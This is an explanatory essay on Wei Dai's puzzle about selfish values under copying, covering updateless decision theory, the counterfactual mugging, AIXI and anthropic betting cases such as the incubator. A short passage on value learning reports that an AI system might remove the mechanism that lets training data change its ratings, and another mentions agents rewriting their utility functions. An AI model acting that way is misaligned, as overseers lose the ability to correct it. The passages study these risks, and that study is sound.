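# Wei Dai's Puzzle About Selfish Values: What "Me" Can Mean to an Agent That Can Be Copied

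## Selfishness, copying and updateless decision theory

Selfishness ordinarily means caring about one's own welfare more than other people's. Decision theory is the formal study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. It usually represents those wants with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, and it places few restrictions on whether the numbers reflect the agent's own comfort or someone else's. In 2011 the computer engineer Wei Dai asked on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI, how one would write selfishness into an agent's decision procedure. Dai assumed that if humans are selfish, evolution made them so. He wanted to know how the selfishness works as a procedure, and what the answer implies about what our values are or should be.

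The problem is clearest in an example Dai gave in the comments on *Where do selfish values come from?* (2011). A machine is about to copy you. Afterwards, one of the two resulting people will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other. Before the copying, which option would an egoist want that person to choose?

Both people will be the egoist's successors. The generous option wins by 2 to 1 if the egoist adds up their pleasure, and by 1 to 0.5 if it averages. More generally, suppose the egoist gives a share *w* of its concern to the successor who chooses and 1 − *w* to the other. The selfish option is then worth *w* and the generous option 2(1 − *w*), so the egoist prefers the generous option whenever *w* is below two thirds, which means it cares less than twice as much about the chooser as about the other copy.

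After the machine has run, the chooser faces the two buttons. It is still an egoist, so it takes the option that gives it 1 unit over the one that gives it nothing. The earlier egoist already knew that there would be a chooser and what the offer would be. The chooser has learned only what it would express as "the chooser is me", and learning this reverses the preference.

So on the adding rule, an egoist that can make itself less selfish before the copying gains one unit by doing so, and it should make the change if it loses less than one unit in the process. Dai stated the example for an egoist with a *perception-determined* utility function, one that depends only on the agent's own stream of experience. The other copy's 2 units are never part of the chooser's experience, so the chooser gives them no value.

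Dai had earlier posed a harsher version in the comments under *the iless eye*, a post about copying and anticipation. In it, the machine labels the two copies A and B at random. A can either push a button and be tortured, or not push it and let B be tortured for longer. Before the copying, you want A to push. Because the labels are random, you also have no way of favouring A over B in advance, which closes the loophole about unequal concern. Dai thought that a real human copy would probably not push, whatever anyone argued, but that an ideally rational one would, because refusing violates consistency over time. To be willing to push, A would have to count the torture of any copy as equally bad.

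One commenter in that thread attributed the problem to how human preferences work. People store much of what they want as wishes about their future experience, and after copying there is no longer a single future for those wishes to be about. Copying a mind therefore "virtually guarantees lack of reflective consistency", the commenter wrote, and thought experiments of this kind change the agent's values drastically while presenting the change as a detail. Another commenter illustrated the point with a robot programmed to maximise H, a register that goes up when things go well. Once there are two robots, "the value of H" could mean the number in this robot's register, or the sum or average over every robot descended from the one deciding. The programmer has to choose a reading, and only the one tied to this robot makes it want one thing before the copying and another after.

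### Values with a "me" in them

Words like "me", "here" and "now" are indexicals, which means that what they refer to depends on who uses them, where and when. *Indexical values* are preferences that contain such words, so two agents in the same world can have identically worded preferences but want different things.

In a hypothetical world with two people, Ann and Bob, and one $100 note, each person wants "money for me". They can agree on every fact about where the note is and still disagree about who should get it.

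| Value | Score if Ann gets the note | Score if Bob gets the note |
|---|---|---|
| "Money for me", held by Ann | 100 | 0 |
| "Money for me", held by Bob | 0 | 100 |
| "Money for Ann", held by either | 100 | 0 |

Scoring an outcome by "money for me" requires knowing both the state of the world and who "me" is. Scoring it by "money for Ann" requires only the state of the world, which makes "money for Ann" a *world-determined* utility function, a rule that scores whole worlds or histories without specifying which person in them is "me". Such a rule need not be impartial, since "money for Ann" favors Ann over Bob. But Bob could hold it too, and then he and Ann would agree on how to rank outcomes.

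Dai encountered the difference two years before the post on selfishness, in *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009). Someone copies you in your sleep, and both of you wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives you vaccine A, and button B gives you vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the clone. You want at least one of you to get a vaccine that works. Suppose exactly one of the vaccines works, and each is equally likely to be that one. Because the rooms are identical, your counterpart presses whatever button you press, so A or B succeeds half the time and C always succeeds.

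The answer is obvious, but the standard method of scoring each option by its consequences for the person who presses the button does not produce it. The value of "immunizes me with vaccine A" depends on what the other copy got, so it has no utility of its own, whereas "immunizes both of us with vaccine A" does. Once the consequences include both people, the probability that you are the original rather than the clone no longer affects the calculation.

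### Updateless decision theory

Later in 2009, Dai built a general theory on that move. *Towards a New Decision Theory* asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm has access to its own source code, S, and to a string, X, that holds all its memories and sensory data. It must output a string, Y, which is its decision.

Dai treated the universe as a program that runs S somewhere inside it. Choosing Y then has a definite effect: every program that calls S with input X receives Y. The effect also reaches any other piece of code that logically must give the same output as S, for instance a copy of S, or a simulation that someone runs to predict it. Since the agent may not know which program its universe is, it carries a list of candidates, P1, P2 and so on. A run of P1 from start to finish is an execution history, E1, and likewise for the others. The agent's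 preferences are a utility function U over whole lists of histories. For each output Y it might give, the agent estimates how likely each list of histories would be, and it returns the output with the highest value of

Sum of P_Y(⟨E1, E2, …⟩) × U(⟨E1, E2, …⟩).

This became known as *updateless decision theory*, or UDT. An ordinary Bayesian agent who sees something sets the probability of every world that conflicts with it to zero, rescales the rest and then chooses. A UDT agent doesn't update its probabilities this way. It uses its observation X to identify which calls to S it is answering, and it judges the answer by the beliefs it started with, across all the histories the answer affects. In 2010 Dai revised the theory so that the agent chooses its whole policy, a complete table of outputs for inputs, at once.

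A UDT agent can still learn. In Dai's example, someone draws balls without replacement from an urn that starts with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent gives the probability that the ball will be red, and better predictions earn a better score. The best policy is to answer with the share of red balls among those left, which is one half at the start and four ninths if the first ball is red. A Bayesian would give the same answers, and the UDT agent finds them by choosing the policy that scores best over all possible orders of drawing.

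U takes only histories as input, which matters for selfishness. A history can contain Ann, Bob, an original, a clone and every pleasure that any of them feels, but U has no input that specifies which of them is "me". A UDT agent can care about some copies more than others, as long as the weights are fixed in advance and do not depend on which copy it finds itself to be.

Applying the formula to the copied egoist's choice removes the conflict. If U adds the pleasure of both copies, the agent before copying wants the other copy to get the 2 units, and the chooser, using the same U, hands them over. If U gives the chooser three quarters of the weight, the selfish option wins by 0.75 to 0.5, and the agent before copying and the chooser again agree. The formula doesn't determine which weights are right, only that they must stay the same when the agent learns which copy it is.

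### The counterfactual mugging

Copying can set an agent against its earlier self, and so can a coin toss. In *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), Vladimir Nesov imagined a visit from Omega, an entirely honest being that can predict your decisions. Omega has tossed a fair coin. It came up tails, and Omega asks you for $100. If it had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided it predicted that you would pay on tails. You had no warning of the game, and you will never meet Omega again.

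| Policy | Heads | Tails | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. After the toss, an agent that updates on what it sees gives tails a probability of 1, so it compares only losing $100 with losing nothing. Nesov also stipulated that the coin would land the same way in nearly all branches of a quantum multiverse, so nobody can justify paying by pointing to another self who collects the money in a different branch.

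A UDT agent pays. Dai wrote the case as a short program (with heads and tails swapped) in which the agent starts with $100. If it pays, it ends up with nothing on one side of the coin and $10,100 on the other, an average of $5,050. If it refuses, it keeps $100 either way, so the difference is Nesov's $4,950. With these sums, paying is the better policy even if Omega is fallible, as long as it raises the probability that Omega predicts payment by more than one percentage point.

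Many commenters would not pay, because the coin has already landed and handing over $100 cannot change the result. The usual reply is that people who would pay do better on average, and if you want to be that kind of person, you have to pay when asked. One commenter proposed a rival being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would *refuse* Omega. This weakens the case for a blanket rule of paying. But if you will meet only one of the two, and No-mega gives payers nothing, paying Omega is still the better policy unless the chance of meeting No-mega exceeds about 33 per cent. The right policy depends on the agent's initial beliefs, as it already does in UDT.

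An agent is *reflectively consistent* if, by its own standards, it would not choose to replace its decision procedure or its values. The agent that updates is not reflectively consistent, because before the toss it would, by its own calculation, spend up to $4,950 to become an agent that pays. The copied egoist is not reflectively consistent either, because before the copying it prefers not to be an egoist afterwards.

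The two failures have different causes. Selfishness plays no essential part in the mugging. If the money went to and from a famine charity, an agent that cared only about famine relief would still refuse to pay after updating on tails, even though before the toss it would want to be an agent that pays. Its values stay the same throughout, and it fails because it discards the heads world. In the copying example there is no coin and no doubt about the world, but the agent's values change, because "pleasure for me" covers two people before the copying and one person after it. UDT fixes the first problem by never discarding a world and the second by allowing only values that don't refer to "me".

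The egoist fails the test of reflective consistency, but when it chooses, it has no complaint about itself, because it wanted the 1 unit and got it. The test concerns only what an agent thinks of its own design, and an agent can pass it with worthless aims, such as filling the world with paperclips. Still, the test matters to people who design AI systems, because an agent that fails will change itself if it gets the chance, which makes its present values a poor guide to what it will later do. With this in mind, Abram Demski studied several versions of UDT in *Understanding Trust* (2025), asking which properties of an agent will last when it can modify itself.

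A human egoist who uses UDT to pass the test has to translate selfish preferences into preferences about programs. Dai's 2009 post lists translating an agent's preferences faithfully in this way as a major open problem. It is at least clear what a translation of "money for Ann" would look like, but "money for me" can't be translated until someone settles which person in the history is meant, and after copying there may be two candidates.

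## Wei Dai's three designs for a selfish agent

In his 2011 post *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai listed three possible designs for a selfish AI. He wrote that building one would probably be a bad idea, but that ideas about how to do it might show how selfishness works in people, whose values seem to be at least partly selfish. The post doesn't mention copying, which came up only when a commenter pressed him for another objection.

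One design gives the agent a perception-determined utility function. Dai's example was AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. At each step AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far and maximises its expected total reward across them, as *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) explains. Simpler environments get exponentially more weight. AIXI is uncomputable, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out, so nobody can run it, and it serves as a definition. It is selfish in that it gives no weight to someone else's pleasure unless that pleasure changes its own reward.

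Another design is a UDT agent with a fixed, world-determined utility function that contains a detailed description of the agent. Such an agent values "money for Ann", with enough detail about Ann to pick her out of any history. The designer has to supply the description when creating the agent.

The remaining design also scores whole worlds, but its utility function changes. The agent starts out caring about everyone, and each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation. Suppose eight people wake in separate rooms, four red and four blue. Two rooms of each colour have a window, and one room in each of those pairs has a lamp. The person in the red room with a window and a lamp begins by caring about all eight. Seeing the red wall cuts the number to four, the window cuts it to two, and the lamp leaves one. The agent has become selfish without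 ever needing a description of itself. Two fresh copies of this agent would each care about the other as much as itself until one saw something the other did not.

Dai tested the designs on the counterfactual mugging, where an agent that has seen tails must decide whether to hand over $100. The designs value paying differently, taking refusal as zero:

| Design | Value of paying after seeing tails |
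|---|---|
| Perception-determined utility function | −$100 |
| Fixed function with a description of the agent | +$4,950 |
| Function that narrows with each observation | −$50 |

The perception-determined agent has ruled out heads, so it counts only the loss from paying. The narrowing agent, a kind of UDT agent, still gives heads a probability of one half, but it no longer cares about the person who saw heads, so it places no value on that person's $10,000. Both refuse to pay, though beforehand both would have wanted to be agents that pay, so Dai counted neither as reflectively consistent. The agent with the fixed description pays, as long as the description covers Ann whether the coin lands heads or tails.

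That design passes the test, but Dai thought it could not explain human selfishness, because people are not born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains. He concluded that if humans are selfish, they either have one of the two inconsistent designs now or once had one and have since turned themselves into agents with fixed values.

### Freezing, rewinding and keeping

This might settle the question for an AI, because an AI uses its decision theory to judge that same theory and changes any flaws it finds. An AI whose concern narrows as it observes more would foresee that later observations will narrow it further. That is bad by its present values, so it would replace its changing utility function with a fixed copy of the current one.

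*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formally supports this step. It proves that an agent able to rewrite its own utility function at any time will make only harmless changes if it foresees how a rewrite will alter its behaviour and judges the results by its current utility function. Such an agent playing chess would not exploit a bug that let it set its utility permanently to the maximum, because its later self would stop trying to win. The paper adds that an agent whose utility function changes as it learns, like Dai's narrowing agent, will want to become one that doesn't learn.

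The result depends on the agent using its present values to judge the future. Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that scores each future moment by whatever utility function it will have then. That agent would rewrite its function to give everything the maximum score. Their proof also assumes that the agent's observations cannot depend on how it has modified itself, so it doesn't cover predictors like Omega.

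The values the AI preserves depend on when it can first rewrite itself. In the eight rooms, an agent that could do so on waking would lock in equal concern for all eight people, but if it could do so only after seeing the lamp, it would lock in concern for one. With the mugger, it would pay on any toss whose result it had not seen when it froze its values, because its concern then still covered both of its possible later selves. It would keep refusing to pay on a toss it had already seen land tails.

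Dai did not think that people have to reason like this. He thought they judge themselves by something else, which he called "normativity" or "philosophy" and admitted was mysterious. The person in the room with the lamp might decide that seeing a red wall was never a good reason to stop caring about the people in blue rooms, and that freezing would make this mistake permanent.

This leaves a human with three options. *Freezing* means permanently fixing one's current selfish values, as the AI would. *Rewinding* means returning them to what they were before observation narrowed them. Undoing only the last observation restores concern for one other person, while undoing all three restores concern for everyone and so ends selfishness, which only the narrowing had produced. *Keeping* means going on with values that shift and accepting the inconsistency. Dai suggested that people might intrinsically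 value having a decision theory that isn't too alien to them, which could justify keeping.

Rewinding makes the most sense if humans resemble the narrowing design. A perception-determined agent has only scored its own experience, so it has no wider concern in its past to return to. Dai offered the narrowing design as a possibility and gave no evidence that anyone's values develop that way. It would be surprising if infants began by caring about everyone equally. Someone who favours rewinding could reply that the starting point is an ideal rather than a stage of childhood, but they would then need an ethical argument for adopting it, since there would be no earlier state to restore.

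One commenter suggested that people may act selfishly because of an unexamined and false assumption that other people's experiences are less real than their own, rather than because their values are selfish. If so, they could correct that belief without having to choose between older and newer values. Two participants then agreed that neuroscience alone could not settle the question, because deciding whether a finding is evidence of selfish values or of a mistaken belief is partly a moral judgement.

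Dai did not choose among the options. The only conclusion he drew was that selfishness may raise as many hard philosophical problems as altruism.

### Explanations of where selfishness comes from

Several commenters thought there was little to explain. One wrote that "you're only plumbed into your own nervous system", so you feel only your own pleasures and pains and tend to care only about those. The commenter thought it would be more mysterious to care about pains you can't feel. Dai answered that this was his perception-determined design and had the same problems. The commenter then asked whether the counterfactual mugging was the only objection, given that it has no obviously right answer. Dai replied with the case of the egoist who is about to be copied.

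That was a better objection for this purpose, because it doesn't depend on Omega or on any opinion about coins that might have landed differently. After the copying there are two nervous systems, and the egoist's present one is no more connected to one person's future pleasures than to the other's. The egoist can know why people came to care about their own feelings and still not know which person's feelings to plan for.

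Human values also may not be entirely perception-determined. Another commenter gave the example of caring how many ducks are in a pond near a childhood home. The commenter pointed out that this can't be a wish to *believe* there are many ducks, because a drug could satisfy that wish. People want many things for themselves in the same way, such as a faithful spouse, where a convincing illusion usually isn't what they want.

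The evolutionary reply included a small model. In it, a population of agents has no goals, only randomly chosen algorithms for deciding whose chances of survival to raise or lower. Each agent is equally good at helping itself and helping others. An agent that reproduces leaves exactly one descendant and dies at once, which removes any advantage from helping relatives. After a few generations, the survivors are agents that help themselves, along with a few small groups whose members help one another. The groups tend to fall apart when a member dies or when agents make mistakes about whom they are helping, which leaves the selfish agents. The commenter concluded that preferences indexed to "myself" can arise from starting points with no such index, and suggested looking for decision theories that are stable under evolution.

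Dai said he might have skipped some steps or picked a bad title, because he took the evolutionary origin for granted and was asking what procedure evolution had produced. The model can't show which procedure that was, because selection acts on behaviour, and all three designs could produce much the same behaviour in ordinary life. Another commenter noted that distrust could produce it too, since an agent that expects to meet deceptive adversaries will act selfishly. Every parent in the model also has a single descendant, so no agent ever has two successors with an equal claim to be "me".

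### A pointer in place of a description

A more serious challenge concerned Dai's claim that people lack the self-description that a consistent selfish agent needs. One commenter argued that people don't need one, because a brain can simply point at the person it belongs to. The commenter compared this to a file offset, a number in a computer's memory that gives the location of some data in a file. The number doesn't describe the data. It works because it is on the same computer as the file, and it still works if someone moves the whole computer to another room. On a computer with different files, the same number would lead to different data.

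This does answer the point about birth. A newborn could have a goal that amounts to "look after this body" and fill in the details later from memory or observation, as precisely as it needed. In another commenter's account of how this might happen, infants first form a general concept of a person, with a body and a mind, and apply it to themselves and others. They then learn concern for themselves and others at different rates, depending on how strongly they feel the emotions they see in other people. Since most people feel others' emotions less strongly than their own, they end up somewhat selfish.

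The pointer causes problems when the agent is copied. If you copy a computer along with its files, both machines hold the same offset, and each offset leads to the file on its own machine. If you then edit one file, the same offset leads to different data on each machine. Similarly, both of the egoist's successors will have the goal "look after this body", and their goals will conflict as soon as one can gain by making the other worse off. So the pointer is an indexical value, not a world-determined one, even though it is stored in the brain.

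The egoist could avoid the conflict by looking up what the pointer refers to before being copied, then writing down the answer. This is freezing, and it requires the egoist to choose a description. "The body that walked into the machine" favours the original, if there is one, while "anyone who remembers walking in" covers both people equally. The pointer doesn't determine which to choose, because both descriptions picked out the same person until that day.

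The same commenter had suggested that selfishness, in its usual sense, is just concern for the welfare of a particular individual, which a consistent agent could easily have. Dai replied that he meant a particular individual "that happens to be myself". A bodyguard robot could be devoted to Ann without being selfish. Another participant tested this qualification by asking about an agent that rides in the backpack of the person it cares about, and about a selfish agent that writes a more powerful AI to look after it. In the second case, the agent and the AI share a goal, but only the agent is selfish. If Ann freezes her values, her later self will care about Ann the way that AI cares about the agent, and will be selfish only as long as it remains the person described in those values.

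### Selfishness as something the agent learns

Another reply tried to remove the narrowing agent's reason to freeze. The commenter borrowed an idea from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, who had suggested giving an AI a labeled goal and having it treat its current understanding of that goal as incomplete. Here the label would be "selfishness". Freezing would then be a mistake by the AI's own standards, because it would lock in a guess about what selfishness requires. Each observation would improve the guess by showing the AI which people it is *not*.

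This is a form of value learning, in which an agent is uncertain about its own utility function and uses evidence to narrow down the candidates. The LessWrong page *value learning* describes such an agent, proposed by Daniel Dewey in 2011, which resembles AIXI but weights many possible utility functions by their probabilities. In the eight rooms, the agent would begin with eight candidate goals, one for each person's welfare, each with a probability of one eighth. After seeing the red wall, it would have four, each with a probability of one quarter. The commenter thought this seemed to turn the narrowing design back into the fixed one, since the agent has had a single goal all along and is finding out whose welfare it concerns.

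Whether the agent will try to keep learning depends on its design. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, imagined a system that gives high ratings to outcomes full of machines mimicking happy humans. More training data would lower those ratings. If the system takes the action it currently rates highest, it may remove the mechanism that lets data change its ratings. An agent that is uncertain about a fixed goal avoids this problem in principle, but the problem can return if the agent only approximates that goal. *Value learners & wireheading* points out that when the approximation changes over time, the change can look to the agent like unwanted value drift.

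Copying causes problems even for an ideal value learner. The person in the eight rooms is already one of the eight before looking around and can find out which one by observation, but an egoist about to be copied has no fact to discover about which successor will be "me". If it gives each successor a probability of one half anyway, it prefers the generous option before the copying, by 1 unit to 0.5, and its preference still reverses once the chooser learns that it is the chooser. The agent could avoid this reversal if both copies were trying to learn about the same person, but then one of them would be working for the other.

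### Whether AIXI refuses the mugger

The longest dispute in the thread was about whether AIXI would refuse to pay. Dai defended the claim that it would, using a simplified AIXI that considers only two worlds, heads and tails, and initially gives them equal probability. When it learns that the coin landed tails, it eliminates the heads world, so paying is a pure loss.

His questioner objected that the real AIXI has no hypothesis labelled "the tails world". It has a vast number of programs that could generate its observations, and many of them fit a coin landing tails. Someone would also have to explain Omega's offer to AIXI through its observations, and perhaps the programs that fit the whole explanation are ones in which paying brings a reward. That is possible, but such programs would misdescribe the case, since Nesov stipulated in *Counterfactual Mugging* that what you do when asked changes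 nothing else in reality. An AIXI that has understood this expects no reward for paying, so it refuses.

Another commenter proposed having AIXI maximise revenue across all its copies in a multiverse, so that the copies who saw heads would count. The reply was to replace Omega's coin with the quadrillionth digit of pi. That digit is the same in every universe, so no copy collects the $10,000, but an agent that didn't yet know the digit would still want to commit to paying.

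A commenter also objected that AIXI can't understand copies of itself. AIXI is uncomputable but considers only computable worlds, so none of those worlds can contain AIXI. If Omega made its prediction by running a copy of AIXI, all of AIXI's models of that copy would be wrong. The commenter later granted that this objection was oversimplified and that the answer depends on how one specifies the problem and AIXI.

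Wyeth and Hutter (2025) work on the limitation directly in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They compare the original AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without believing that the game is simulating them. They favour a variant that uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that can answer questions about programs that consult it. This variant is no harder to compute than the worlds it considers, so those worlds can include agents like itself.

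In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) go further by describing agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more reward if both cooperate than if both defect. Such an agent will cooperate with an identical copy in this game because it treats its own choice as evidence of what the copy will choose.

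An agent like this can represent its copies but is still selfish in Dai's sense. It cooperates because the copy's cooperation benefits the agent itself. In the copied egoist's case, the other copy makes no choice and can't give anything back, so the chooser would still take 1 unit for itself. The agent also wouldn't pay Omega, because it updates on what it sees and has ruled out heads by the time Omega asks.

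## The case for fixing selfish values in place

An egoist who freezes their values replaces the word "me" with a fixed rule for scoring whole worlds, so anyone who favours freezing has to say what that rule should be.

The obvious way to write down selfish values is to label each person in each possible world "me" or "not me", and score the world by what happens to the people labelled "me". This labelling is easy in ordinary life, because each person has one body and one future. It is harder when two people have an equal claim to be "me", or when you were never born but someone exactly like you was, and both problems come up in a single bet.

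### The incubator bet

The bet is based on a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In an otherwise empty world, a machine called the incubator tosses a fair coin. On heads it creates one person, and on tails it creates two, in separate cells that look the same. Nobody can tell whether anyone else exists. The machine offers each person a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. If each extra dollar is worth as much to you as the last, what is the most you should pay for the ticket?

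In this case, unlike with the copying machine and the counterfactual mugging, you can't ask what an earlier self would have wanted. The LessWrong user Beluga pointed out in *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* (2014) that it is meaningless to ask what you should have committed to before the toss, because whether you exist depends on how the coin lands.

UDT still gives definite answers for altruists. The people are identical and have the same information, so either all of them buy at a price of *x* dollars or none do. A total utilitarian, who cares about the sum of everyone's money, values buying at

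0.5(−*x*) + 0.5 × 2(1 − *x*) = 1 − 1.5*x*,

which is positive for any price below 2/3 of a dollar. An average utilitarian doesn't count the second winner as an extra gain. For this agent, buying is worth

0.5(−*x*) + 0.5(1 − *x*) = 0.5 − *x*,

so the highest acceptable price is 1/2.

The same two numbers appear in a long dispute over the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a woman wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with a drug erasing her memory in between. "Halfers" think that on waking she should give heads a probability of one half, and "thirders" think one third. People often apply the same labels to the prices, calling someone who pays up to 50 cents for the tails ticket a halfer and someone who pays up to 67 cents a thirder.

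In *Anthropic decision theory* (2011), Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tried to find the right price without settling the probability. He imagined running the incubator a million times, with everyone guessing tails. About two thirds of the people would be right, but in only half of the runs. Which figure matters depends on what the guesses are for.

A probability doesn't determine a price alone, because each buyer must also decide whether to count the other person's purchase as a result of their own choice. A total utilitarian will pay up to 2/3 if they give tails a probability of one half and count both purchases, or if they give tails a probability of two thirds and count only their own. An agent that uses the higher probability and also counts both purchases will pay up to 4/5, which is too much because it counts the second person twice.

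### Selfishness as an average

Armstrong derived the altruists' prices from the assumption that agents with the same knowledge and preferences won't pay to change one another's decisions. This assumption doesn't apply to selfish people in the two cells, whose preferences differ because each wants money for a different person. Armstrong compared them with average utilitarians instead. A selfish buyer loses *x* on heads and gains 1 − *x* on tails, and an average utilitarian counts the same loss and gain. Armstrong proposed as an axiom that agents who face the same options, probabilities and payoffs should decide alike, which gives the selfish buyer a price of 1/2.

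The comparison works only if the average covers the incubator's creations and nobody else, because a selfish buyer has no reason to pay more when bystanders also exist. An average utilitarian who cared about everyone would pay up to about 65 cents if there were ten bystanders, and the price would approach two-thirds of a dollar as their number grew.

Dai raised a different problem in a comment that Armstrong quoted in *Anthropic Decision Theory IV* (2011). Dai asked what a selfish person should do if she learns that she is in Room 1, where the incubator always puts the first person it creates, and is offered a ticket that costs $*x* and pays $1 on *heads*. Armstrong worked out two answers. Before she knows her room, she reasons that on tails there is only a 50 per cent chance that she is the person in Room 1 who will have to pay. Committing to buy is then worth 0.5(1 − *x*) + 0.5(−*x*/2),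 so she would commit to any price below 2/3. Once she knows that she is in Room 1, she is certain to pay, so buying is worth 0.5(1 − *x*) + 0.5(−*x*) and her limit falls to 1/2.

Armstrong accepted that this was a problem for selfish agents, because telling them where they are changes their utility as well as their information. Averaging over two people therefore doesn't fix the buyer's selfish values in place, because she does it only until she learns her room number and then goes back to caring about one.

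Dai also thought the method went wrong in simpler cases. Suppose someone tosses a coin, tells 99 people how it landed and tells one other person the opposite. You hear "heads". Intuitively, you should pay up to 99 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads. But suppose you average only over the people who might be you, meaning those who heard "heads". If the ticket costs *x* dollars, their average gain is 1 − *x* on heads and their average loss is *x* on tails, so you will pay only 50 cents. Armstrong replied that averaging over all 100 people gives the right answer of 99 cents. Dai answered that a selfish agent wouldn't average over all 100, just as the woman who knew she was in Room 1 no longer averaged over both rooms. Dai added that in an infinite universe, where someone somewhere hears every possible message, such an agent would never change its betting odds. Armstrong tentatively answered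 that the agent should also account for the fact that people are far more likely to hear "heads" when the coin lands heads.

### A gnome in each cell

Beluga argued in October 2014 that selfish people should pay up to 2/3 for the ticket. In the argument, a gnome sits in each of two cells before the coin is tossed. If a human appears in its cell, the gnome adopts that human's goals and advises on the ticket. A gnome is certain to see a human if the coin lands tails but has only a 50 per cent chance if it lands heads. When a human appears, the gnome therefore raises its probability of tails from one half to two thirds, and it tells a selfish human to pay up to 2/3. This is ordinary reasoning from evidence, because the gnome's existence never depended on the coin. Beluga saw no reason for the human to ignore the advice.

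The trouble is that the same gnome would tell an average utilitarian to pay up to 2/3 and a total utilitarian to pay up to 4/5, and UDT gives lower prices for both. A commenter called lackofcheese found the source of the discrepancy in the gnome whose cell stays empty. Before the toss, each gnome gives a probability of 1/4 to heads with an empty cell, 1/4 to heads with a human in its cell, and 1/2 to tails. If the humans are selfish, buying is worth

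0.25(0) + 0.25(−*x*) + 0.5(1 − *x*) = 0.5 − 0.75*x*,

and the highest acceptable price is 2/3. The zero is there because a gnome with an empty cell has no human to care about and doesn't mind what the person in the other cell loses. A total utilitarian would mind. With −*x* in place of the zero, and two winners on tails, the sum becomes 1 − 1.5*x* and the price is 2/3, as it should be. If the zero stays, the price is 4/5.

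So the gnome's advice is good for a human only if the two agree about every possible world, including worlds in which that human never exists. The zero assigned to those worlds could be any number, because the same constant appears whether or not the human buys and so cancels out. The number would matter if the choice affected the chance that the human exists, since a selfish agent would then need to put a value on its own existence.

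Armstrong came to agree that this was the gap in the 2011 argument. Selfish people and average utilitarians value outcomes the same way in worlds where they exist, but they may value them differently in worlds where they don't. The commenter Manfred had come close to the same point in 2011 with a variant that uses a second coin. There, heads produces one person half the time and nobody otherwise, while tails always produces one person in one of two separate worlds. Each buyer still loses *x* on heads and gains 1 − *x* on tails, yet an average utilitarian now pays up to 2/3. Armstrong responded by restricting the axiom to situations with the same possible worlds and the same number of people in each. The restriction excludes Manfred's case but leaves open how a selfish person should value a world that she isn't in.

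### Worlds without you

The argument also works without gnomes. Suppose the two possible people, Ann and Bob, are identical except for their names. Heads creates one of them at random and tails creates both. If Ann is indifferent to worlds without her, she will do the same calculation as the gnome and pay up to 2/3. Bob, reasoning in the same way about worlds without him, will pay up to the same price.

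In a second post in 2014, Armstrong questioned whether a selfish person has to be indifferent in this way. In the world where only Bob exists, Bob is exactly like Ann. If you learned that your friend was a perfect copy of someone who had never existed, you probably wouldn't treat them any differently, and Ann could take the same attitude to herself. She might value whoever most resembles her in worlds where she is absent, much as the philosopher Robert Nozick held that a person survives as their "closest continuer". Bob's loss then counts as hers, so the zero becomes −*x* and the price returns to 1/2.

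A later version of Armstrong's paper includes both kinds of selfishness. It calls Ann "physically" selfish if she values only herself, and "psychologically" selfish if she also values her double in worlds without Ann. The table shows how each agent scores a purchase.

| What the agent values | Heads, only Ann (1/4) | Heads, only Bob (1/4) | Tails, both (1/2) | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
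| Everyone's total money | −*x* | −*x* | 2 − 2*x* | 2/3 |
| Everyone's average money | −*x* | −*x* | 1 − *x* | 1/2 |
| Ann only | −*x* | 0 | 1 − *x* | 2/3 |
| Ann, or her double if she is absent | −*x* | −*x* | 1 − *x* | 1/2 |

All four rules are world-determined, and UDT can use any of them. Ann could also give partial weight to her double. If she counts Bob's loss at half its value in the world without her, her price is 4/7 of a dollar, or about 57 cents.

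Armstrong concluded that arguing about which rule is truly selfish is pointless. In the everyday sense, Ann is selfish if she cares about her own future and not other people's, which assumes that she has only one future. Both rules fit this idea in every situation people have actually faced, and they differ only in cases it never covered. The difference also matters outside the incubator, since a psychologically selfish person would happily use a teleporter that scans them, builds a copy elsewhere and destroys the original, while a physically selfish person might refuse.

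One commenter thought this went too far, because early humans who agreed that sparrows and crows were birds might have argued about the first penguin they saw even if there was a best answer. That is a fair point, since disagreement about a strange case doesn't prove that it has no answer. But someone who wants to freeze their values today needs to know which answer is best, and they can't work that out from the ordinary meaning of "selfish".

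Beluga then tried to defend the lower price on behalf of an egoist who would pay the counterfactual mugger but would pay no more than 50 cents for the ticket. The person who sees the mugger's coin land heads and the person who sees it land tails share an earlier self, and the egoist's concern for the future depends on that connection. Two people whom the incubator might have put in the same cell have no shared past, so the egoist sees no reason to treat them as one person. The reply was that an egoist who knows which cell they are in still doesn't know how the coin landed, so they have to give some weight to each world in which they might exist, which leads back to 2/3.

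### A buyer who learns her name

Another way of arriving at 50 cents also faces an objection. Suppose Ann doesn't yet know whether she is Ann or Bob. In each world she averages over the people who could be her, and she ignores any world with no such person. There is one such person on heads and two on tails, but because she averages, she still pays up to 50 cents. Then she learns that she is Ann, which rules out the world containing only Bob. Tails is now twice as likely as heads, so her price rises to about 67 cents. It would have risen by the same amount if she had learned that she was Bob.

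She will therefore turn down a ticket at 55 cents, even though she knows she would want it after learning her name, whichever it was. The commenter who raised the case noted that UDT often requires people to accept a loss, but that somebody in another possible world gains from it, as when paying the mugger makes the $10,000 prize possible. Here, turning down the ticket helps neither Ann nor Bob.

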